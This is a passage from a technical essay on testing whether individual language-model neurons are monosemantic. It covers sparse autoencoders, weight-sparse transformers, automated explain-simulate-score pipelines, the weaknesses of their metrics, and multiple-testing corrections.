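If features correspond to combinations of neurons, a better unit of analysis might be the combination itself. A sparse autoencoder tries to find these combinations without labels. It approximates the vector **x** of a layer's activations as

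$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

where each **d**ᵢ is a learned direction, **b** is a fixed vector and *f*ᵢ(**x**) says how strongly direction *i* is present. Training rewards an accurate approximation and penalises large values of *f*ᵢ, so most of them are zero on any given token. There can be many more directions than neurons. For the 21 neurons above, a successful autoencoder would learn 70 directions, including one that points equally along A, B and C. That direction would be active on "social security" alone.

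Bricken and colleagues tested this on a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 directions on 8 billion activation vectors, and studied one with 4,096 directions most closely. They call the learned directions "features", so here the word refers to something inside the model, not a property of the text.

One direction responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the direction was active, and 98% of those on which its activation was above 5. When the researchers fixed its activation at a high value, the model produced Arabic script. They also found a very similar direction in a second transformer trained from a different random seed.

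No single neuron corresponded to this direction, which had substantial weights on at least 27 neurons. Only one neuron in the layer had any Arabic text among its 20 strongest examples, and it had just one. The mixed-language neuron's activations correlated best with the direction, but Arabic accounted for only a small part of its activity. An analyst who examined the 512 neurons one at a time would almost certainly have missed that the model represents Arabic script.

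In a broader comparison, one of the researchers rated 162 neurons and learned directions without knowing which were which. He looked at examples from the whole range of activations, not just the strongest. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he couldn't form a hypothesis about it. The median learned direction scored 12, and the team considered scores above 8 quite interpretable. When a language model used written explanations to predict which tokens each unit would promote, it was right 74% of the time for the directions and 58% for the neurons, where guessing would give 50%.

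These large differences come from a very small model trained on a wide range of text, so features probably share its 512 neurons more than they share neurons in the middle layers of a larger model. The median score of 0 is therefore weak evidence about a French neuron in Pythia 6.9B, though it is strong evidence about this layer.

### Faults in the learned directions

The learned directions are also imperfect. The Arabic direction was inactive on several examples of the prefix "al-", where another direction for Arabic script was active instead. When the Arabic direction's activation was very low, only 25% of the tokens were in Arabic script. An analyst would need to check the direction's precision and recall, just as for a neuron.

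The number of directions that respond to one kind of text also depends on the size of the autoencoder. In an autoencoder with 512 directions, one responded to base64, a way of writing binary data as text. With 4,096 directions, three did, and with 16,384, many more did. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting. An autoencoder therefore doesn't determine what counts as one feature, because the analyst chooses how finely it divides the text.

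Approximating the MLP layer's activations also loses some information, whereas a neuron's activation is exactly what the model computes. When the researchers replaced the activations with the 4,096-direction approximation, the model kept 79% of the improvement in loss that the layer normally provides. With the largest autoencoder, it kept 94.5%.

In 2026, Fereidouni and colleagues found that autoencoder directions separated labelled categories better than the model's own units did, although their score doesn't directly measure monosemanticity. But in a survey from the same year, Barez and colleagues list several ways autoencoders fail, including directions that never activate, duplicated directions and results that change with the random seed. Arora and colleagues note that methods trained with labels often outperform autoencoders. They recommend explaining as much as possible with neurons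 before assuming that another set of directions is better.

### The case for neurons in larger models

As part of their case for studying neurons, Arora and colleagues found that about 200 neurons can reproduce verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. They also studied how the instruction-tuned version answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For this question, they traced 257 influential neurons and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These 23 fell into six groups, with roles such as representing Texas or promoting the name of a capital.

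The researchers tested each group by multiplying its neurons' activations by a constant. This changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Suppressing the Texas group, for example, made the model name the capital of a different state. They then took one neuron from the group that promotes capitals and tested it on 50 questions about different places. Rescaling this neuron alone could change the top answer from the capital to the state for most of the questions.

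That is good evidence that single neurons can have large, understandable effects in a fairly modern model, but much weaker evidence that those neurons are monosemantic. If we traced the example neurons A, B and C only on sentences about social security, we would find a tiny, accurate circuit and never see their other 27 phrases. Some of the descriptions in the Dallas example also fit their groups loosely. One neuron in the Dallas group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the group that promotes "Austin" has a description about words ending in "un".

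### Training models with fewer connections

Researchers can train a model to have cleaner units instead of searching for better ones in an existing model. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) forced most of the weights in small transformers to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then had few connections, which discouraged the model from spreading a concept over many neurons.

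The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. The circuits for these tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss. The quotation-mark circuit used two MLP neurons. One was positive after either kind of opening mark, and the other was positive after a double mark and negative after a single one.

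The sign of the second neuron's activation indicates which mark opened the string, so "on" and "off" don't describe it fully. Gao and colleagues found other units whose activation size was also informative, including one that had larger values for more deeply nested lists. Forcing a model to be simpler therefore doesn't guarantee that its neurons will have only two activation levels.

It also doesn't guarantee that units will be monosemantic. When the researchers checked units from the quotation-mark circuit on the full range of training text, some responded to exactly one thing and others didn't. On more complex tasks, concepts were often still spread over several units that also had other functions, though much less than in ordinary models. The researchers suggest that a little superposition within small groups may be useful to a model, or that their models were too narrow to avoid it.

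*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) applies the approach to single weights. It reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in such models can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models, including the smallest Pythia. But weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them to match the best language models. An analyst who finds a two-peaked neuron in one of the best models still has to check whether it is part of a group.

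## Can the check be automated for every neuron in a model?

Reading 60 examples from a neuron's upper peak gives a 95% chance of finding a second feature that causes 5% of its activations. At ten seconds per example, this takes about ten minutes for one neuron. For the roughly 524,000 neurons of Pythia 6.9B, it would take about 87,000 hours to read over 31 million examples. Researchers have therefore used language models to read the examples. The models are good enough to find candidates and reject bad descriptions, but the usual scores can't show that a neuron has only one feature.

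### Explain, simulate, score

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced the standard pipeline in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They used GPT-4 to explain the neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model with 1.5 billion parameters.

1. Run GPT-2 on a large collection of text and record the neuron's activation on every token.
2. Show GPT-4 a few excerpts with the strongest activations and ask for a short explanation of what the neuron responds to.
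3. Give the explanation to a fresh copy of GPT-4, the simulator, along with other excerpts. Ask it to predict the neuron's activation on each token.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

If *aᵢ* is the actual activation on token *i*, *sᵢ* is the predicted one, and bars mark averages, the score is

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})(s_i - \bar{s})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})^2}}$$

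The score is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the neuron's activity, even if the two are on different scales. If a neuron is equally active on two of five tokens and the simulator predicts activity on only one of them, the score is 0.61.

Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of class notes, describe a second score that measures the effect on GPT-2's output. It replaces the neuron's activations with the simulator's predictions and measures how much the next-token probabilities change. It then compares this change with the one caused by fixing the neuron at its mean:

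$$\text{ablation score} = 1 - \frac{\text{average change with predicted activations}}{\text{average change with the mean}}$$

An explanation scores 0 on this measure if its predictions are no better than a constant. Bills and colleagues mostly used the correlation because it took much less compute and tracked the ablation score reasonably well.

OpenAI's announcement, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, reports results for all 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL. The vast majority of explanations scored poorly. Over 1,000 neurons, fewer than 1%, had an explanation that scored at least 0.8, and OpenAI described most of these neurons as "not very interesting". GPT-4's explanations were worse than those written by people. The method did worse on later layers and on larger models.

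The team also searched for directions in activation space that were easier to explain than single neurons. In the one layer they compared, the directions scored 0.72 on average and the neurons 0.15. But they had adjusted each direction to raise its score, so a large part of the gap is expected.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. Researchers now often apply the method to sparse autoencoder directions instead of neurons, and cheaper explainers with only 8 billion parameters are available. Many researchers have also replaced the token-by-token simulation with the simpler question of whether an excerpt activates the unit. The basic design has lasted, though. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) still describes explaining the strongest examples and testing the explanation on other text as the standard procedure.

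### What a score of 0.8 allows

Suppose a neuron is either on or off and is on for only a small share of tokens. The correlation between the neuron and a yes-or-no explanation is then approximately

$$\rho \approx \sqrt{A \times B}$$

where *A* is the share of tokens fitting the explanation that turn the neuron on, and *B* is the share of the neuron's "on" tokens that fit the explanation. If every French token turns the neuron on, *A* is 1. A score of 0.8 then requires *B* to be only 0.64, so the explanation "French text" could score 0.8 while 36% of the neuron's activations came from something else.

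That calculation assumes a random sample of text. Bills and colleagues had difficulty with random samples because most neurons are rarely active, so they also reported a "top-and-random" score. According to Huang and colleagues, this score uses five excerpts with very high activations and five random ones. Using this mix makes a second feature much easier to miss.

A neuron might respond to French and to chess notation, each on 0.5% of tokens, with French raising its activation by 6σ and chess by 5σ. Half of its activations would then come from chess. But if we treat tokens as independent, the five strongest tokens in a pool of 50,000 64-token excerpts have only about an 8% chance of including any chess notation. If chess notation fills whole excerpts, the five random excerpts include one only 2.5% of the time. GPT-4 would therefore usually see French but no chess notation, write "French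 text", and get a score close to the maximum, but the same explanation couldn't score much above 0.7 on ordinary text.

Purely random samples fail differently, because they often contain nothing that activates the neuron. Zhang and Wang imagine a unit that responds to mentions of Socrates or Los Angeles and is active on about 0.01% of tokens. Ten random excerpts of 64 tokens would have at most a 6% chance of including even one such mention. Without one, the explanations "Socrates", "Los Angeles" and "nothing at all" would fit the test text equally well.

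The explanation can also be too broad. EleutherAI describes a unit that is active on the word "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word 'stop'" covers all of the unit's activations, but also many cases where the unit is inactive. EleutherAI considers simulation scoring too lenient towards such explanations. Bills and colleagues had also noticed the problem, and in their list of contributions they credit Leo Gao with discovering a "don't stop" neuron and with first noticing that explanations were too broad.

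### Testing the best explanations

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues checked a random 300 of the roughly 1,700 GPT-2 explanations that had scored at least 0.8. For each explanation, they asked GPT-3.5 for 20 words or phrases that fit it, then put each one in a sentence to see whether the neuron was active. They also searched a large collection of text for strings that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether these fit the explanation.

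On average, the neuron was active on 64% of the test strings that fit its explanation, and 50% of the strings that activated it fit the explanation. Huang and colleagues call the first figure precision and the second recall because they treat the explanation as the detector and the neuron's activity as the truth. The names swap if the neuron is treated as the detector. The average F1, which is the same either way, was 0.56.

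One neuron with the explanation "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. It was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia.

The results don't show that all these neurons are polysemantic. Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as "on", which is a low cutoff. Suppose a neuron's two bell curves are centred at −3 and 2, with a standard deviation of 1, and its only feature appears on 0.1% of tokens. About 0.13% of the other tokens would then have positive activations by chance, so most positive activations would occur on tokens without the feature. A cutoff between the peaks would be fairer for a two-peaked neuron.

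The 300 explanations all had GPT-4 scores between 0.8 and 1. Within that range, explanations with higher scores didn't have higher F1 scores (the correlation was −0.1), so an explanation that scored 0.95 was no more reliable than one that scored 0.8. A range this narrow can hide a relationship that would appear across a wider one.

#### Do the explanations find neurons that matter?

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the explanations identify neurons that GPT-2 uses. They chose tasks that depend on a particular concept, such as naming a country's capital or putting a verb in the past tense. They gave a set of neurons their values from a different input and checked whether the answer changed to match that input. For instance, if the neurons represent the country, giving them their values from a prompt about France should change the answer to "Paris".

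On most tasks, neurons selected by their explanations had about as much effect as randomly selected ones. Only those selected by explanations about numbers had more effect than the random selection. Neurons whose activations correlated with the relevant words had far more effect on every task. So the layers did contain influential neurons, but the explanations were a poor way to find them.

Huang and colleagues found no task on which changing a single neuron changed the answer. This isn't true of all models, since Arora and colleagues changed Llama's answer from a capital to a state by rescaling one neuron. The test is also poorly suited to two-peaked neurons. One of Huang and colleagues' examples swaps a neuron's value between "The year after 2023 is" and "The year after 2000 is". A neuron that is on for all years has nearly the same value in both prompts, so the swap would have almost no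 effect even if the model relied on the neuron to recognise a year.

### Tests for the scores themselves

If a score doesn't distinguish good explanations from bad ones, a better explainer won't help. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) compared 18 metrics by deliberately damaging labels that correctly described what a unit responds to. The Missing Labels Test removes a random half of the positive labels, which simulates an explanation that is too narrow. The Extra Labels Test doubles the number of positive labels by adding them to random inputs, which simulates an explanation that is too broad. A useful metric should fall in both tests.

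The table shows some common metrics for an ideal neuron whose activation is 1 on 1% of tokens and 0 on the rest.

| Metric | Correct labels | Half removed | Doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of "on" tokens that have the label | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Share of labelled tokens that are "on" | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.995 | 0.99 |
| Difference in mean activation | 1 | 0.995 | 0.5 |
| F1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
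| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Accuracy hardly changes because most tokens have neither the label nor a high activation. Similarly, missing labels barely affect the difference in means, because the 500 unlabelled "on" tokens are averaged with 99,000 "off" ones.

Oikarinen and colleagues ran both tests on real units from vision and language models and on simulated ideal ones. A metric passed if its score fell noticeably for more than 90% of units in every version. Five metrics passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, intersection over union (the number of inputs with both the label and a high activation, divided by the number with either) and the area under the precision-recall curve. Most failures came from rare features. When a unit was active on more than 10% of inputs, nearly every metric could detect the extra labels.

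A very common check asks people whether a neuron's strongest examples fit its explanation. This measures only the first row of the table, and it failed the Extra Labels Test for every unit. In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues later tried to make crowdsourced checks affordable without restricting them to the strongest examples.

How inputs are sampled matters as much as the formula. Correlation passed on uniformly sampled inputs, but with top-and-random sampling it detected the extra labels for only 60% of real units. The researchers also tested whether the metrics ranked correct explanations above incorrect ones for units with known functions, such as the output units of an image classifier. Correlation scored 0.88 out of 1 with uniform sampling and 0.66 with top-and-random sampling.

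Even these tests overstate how well top-and-random sampling works, because they remove labels at random. About half of a unit's strongest examples then lose their labels, and the score usually falls. But a real second feature can be absent from the strongest examples, as with the chess notation, and then the score doesn't fall.

A metric that passes both tests still doesn't measure monosemanticity. Oikarinen and colleagues allow an explanation to combine several concepts with "or", so "French or chess notation" would get a perfect score for a neuron that responds to exactly those two things. Because the score measures only the description's accuracy, we still have to read the description to see whether it describes one feature.

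### Counting explanations with NeuronScope

*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tries to automate that last step by giving each neuron several explanations. GPT-4o reads the excerpts that activate a neuron most strongly and writes long explanations that include every plausible pattern. It then splits these into sentences with one condition each. A clustering algorithm groups sentences with similar meanings, and the system tries to improve one sentence from each group. In each of up to five rounds, GPT-4o writes eight new versions, and a simulator based on Llama 3.1 8B scores each version by the correlation between the simulated activations and the neuron's real ones.

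The researchers studied four layers in each of three models. The table gives the range of the layer averages.

| Model | Score before refinement | Score after refinement | Clusters per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.33 to 0.46 | 0.39 to 0.52 | 4.5 to 5.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.45 to 0.60 | 0.55 to 0.66 | 2.2 to 2.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.46 to 0.49 | 0.56 to 0.59 | 2.3 to 2.4 |

Refinement raised scores by 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer. The baseline is the same system without refinement, so these results don't show that NeuronScope beats other methods. Liu and colleagues compare it with an established method by printing example descriptions from both side by side. Some of the gain may also come from picking the highest-scoring of up to 40 candidates, unless the final scores were computed on text that wasn't used to pick them.

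I don't think the last column can be read as the number of features per neuron, or that having one cluster is enough to call a neuron monosemantic. NeuronScope clusters GPT-4o's written explanations of a neuron, not the neuron's activations, so the count depends on how GPT-4o words things. One neuron in Llama has three explanations: the token "Rolla" (a town in Missouri), towns known for a particular institution, and the names of any towns or cities. All three fit inside "names of towns". Another neuron's three clusters are altered spellings, irregular strings of letters, and unusual runs of vowels or consonants, which could easily be one feature for odd spelling.

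NeuronScope's clustering method may also be unable to identify a neuron as having one feature. It uses HDBSCAN with a minimum cluster size of two sentences, and by default HDBSCAN doesn't return a single cluster. If the researchers kept that default, a neuron with several sentences would get either no clusters or at least two. The average numbers of clusters per neuron for Gemma and Qwen are not far above two.

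The count can also be too low, because the explanations come from the examples that activate a neuron most strongly. Liu and colleagues analysed only the 200 most frequently active neurons in each layer, which are unlikely to include a neuron that is active on 1% of text.

A count would be more convincing if it were correct on units whose features we know. Someone could build one artificial unit that is active only on French and another that is active on both French and chess notation, then check that the system finds one feature in the first and two in the second. Atkinson and Feucht describe a comparable test of an earlier method, which recovered the correct explanation for 88% of artificial units and about 67% under harder conditions.

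Each explanation should also be tested on new inputs. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does this for image models. It clusters the 20 images that activate a neuron most strongly, proposes concepts for each cluster, and uses an image generator to make new pictures of each concept. One neuron was active on 98% of the new pictures for "curly dense coat" and 26% of those for "small round beards", so the second concept was probably a mistake.

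Testing a neuron on generated examples of a concept can remove false concepts from a list, but it doesn't show what else activates the neuron. Ji and colleagues also select neurons by the ratio of the 99th percentile of their activations to the median. A neuron for a feature present in 0.5% of inputs could fail this test because its "on" values all lie above the 99th percentile.

### A check designed for two peaks

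For a two-peaked neuron, the explainer's examples should come from both peaks and from the dip between them, chosen at random within each range. If the neuron has a gate, strong negative values should be sampled separately. Examples from the dip are especially useful because a second feature with a weaker effect may lie there.

The judge that tests the explanation should see near misses as well as random text. If the explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001", five random excerpts will almost never include "2001". Huang and colleagues calculate the chance as about five times the share of excerpts that contain it, which is 0.5% if one excerpt in 1,000 does. A language model can write near misses. OpenAI raised the scores by asking GPT-4 for possible counterexamples, then revising the explanation to fit the neuron's response to them.

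A sample chosen this way no longer has natural proportions, so the results need to be weighted. Suppose 10,000 of a million ordinary tokens are above the cutoff. The judge reads 200 of these and finds 190 French ones. It also reads 400 of the 990,000 tokens below the cutoff and finds two French ones.

| | Tokens in the text | French in the sample | Estimated French tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the cutoff | 10,000 | 190 of 200 | 9,500 |
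| Below the cutoff | 990,000 | 2 of 400 | 4,950 |

In the raw sample, 190 of 192 French tokens (99%) are above the cutoff. After weighting, the estimate is 9,500 of 14,450, or 66%. Because the sample has only two French tokens below the cutoff, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 94%. If the judge wrongly labeled just 1% of the tokens below the cutoff as French, it would also add 9,900 false French tokens to the estimate, more than the 9,500 real ones above the cutoff. A language detector that takes little compute could pick out likely French passages first, so that the judge reads many more of the doubtful cases.

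#### Testing 100,000 neurons at once

A test that is reliable for one neuron can still produce mostly false positives when run on a whole model. Suppose a test for French neurons wrongly flags 1% of unrelated neurons. Among 100,000 unrelated neurons, it would flag about 1,000. If the model also has 200 French neurons and the test finds 180 of them, only about 15% of the flagged neurons are French neurons.

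Testing more concepts produces more false positives. With 50 concepts, there are 5 million neuron-concept pairs and about 50,000 false positives. If the tests are independent, a neuron that responds to none of the concepts has roughly a 40% chance of matching at least one.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. Keeping the chance of any false positive below 5% across 5 million tests requires a threshold of 0.00000001 for each test. A difference between two averages must then be at least about 5.6 standard errors, instead of 2.3, to pass.

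In *ConceptTracer*, Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026) use a method that takes account of related concepts. They tested 4,608 units in a model for tables of medical data against 660 diagnostic categories, which makes about 3 million pairs. They shuffled the diagnoses among patients, keeping each patient's set together, to remove any real link with the units. They then recorded the highest score anywhere in the model. Repeating this shows how high the best score gets by chance, and a real score has to exceed nearly all of these maxima to pass. Fewer than 1% of the units passed. For text, an analyst should shuffle whole documents, because neighbouring tokens are too similar to count as separate evidence.

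Passing a corrected test shows only that a difference is unlikely to be due to chance. With 10,000 independent tokens of French and 10,000 of English, a gap of 0.08σ between the averages reaches 5.6 standard errors, yet the two histograms would overlap by about 97%. An automated search for two-peaked neurons therefore also needs a minimum gap or a maximum overlap.

Retesting the flagged neurons on new text is another good filter. Of the 1,000 false finds, about ten would pass a second independent test at the 1% level. But this removes only errors due to chance, not those that come from testing on too narrow a range of text.
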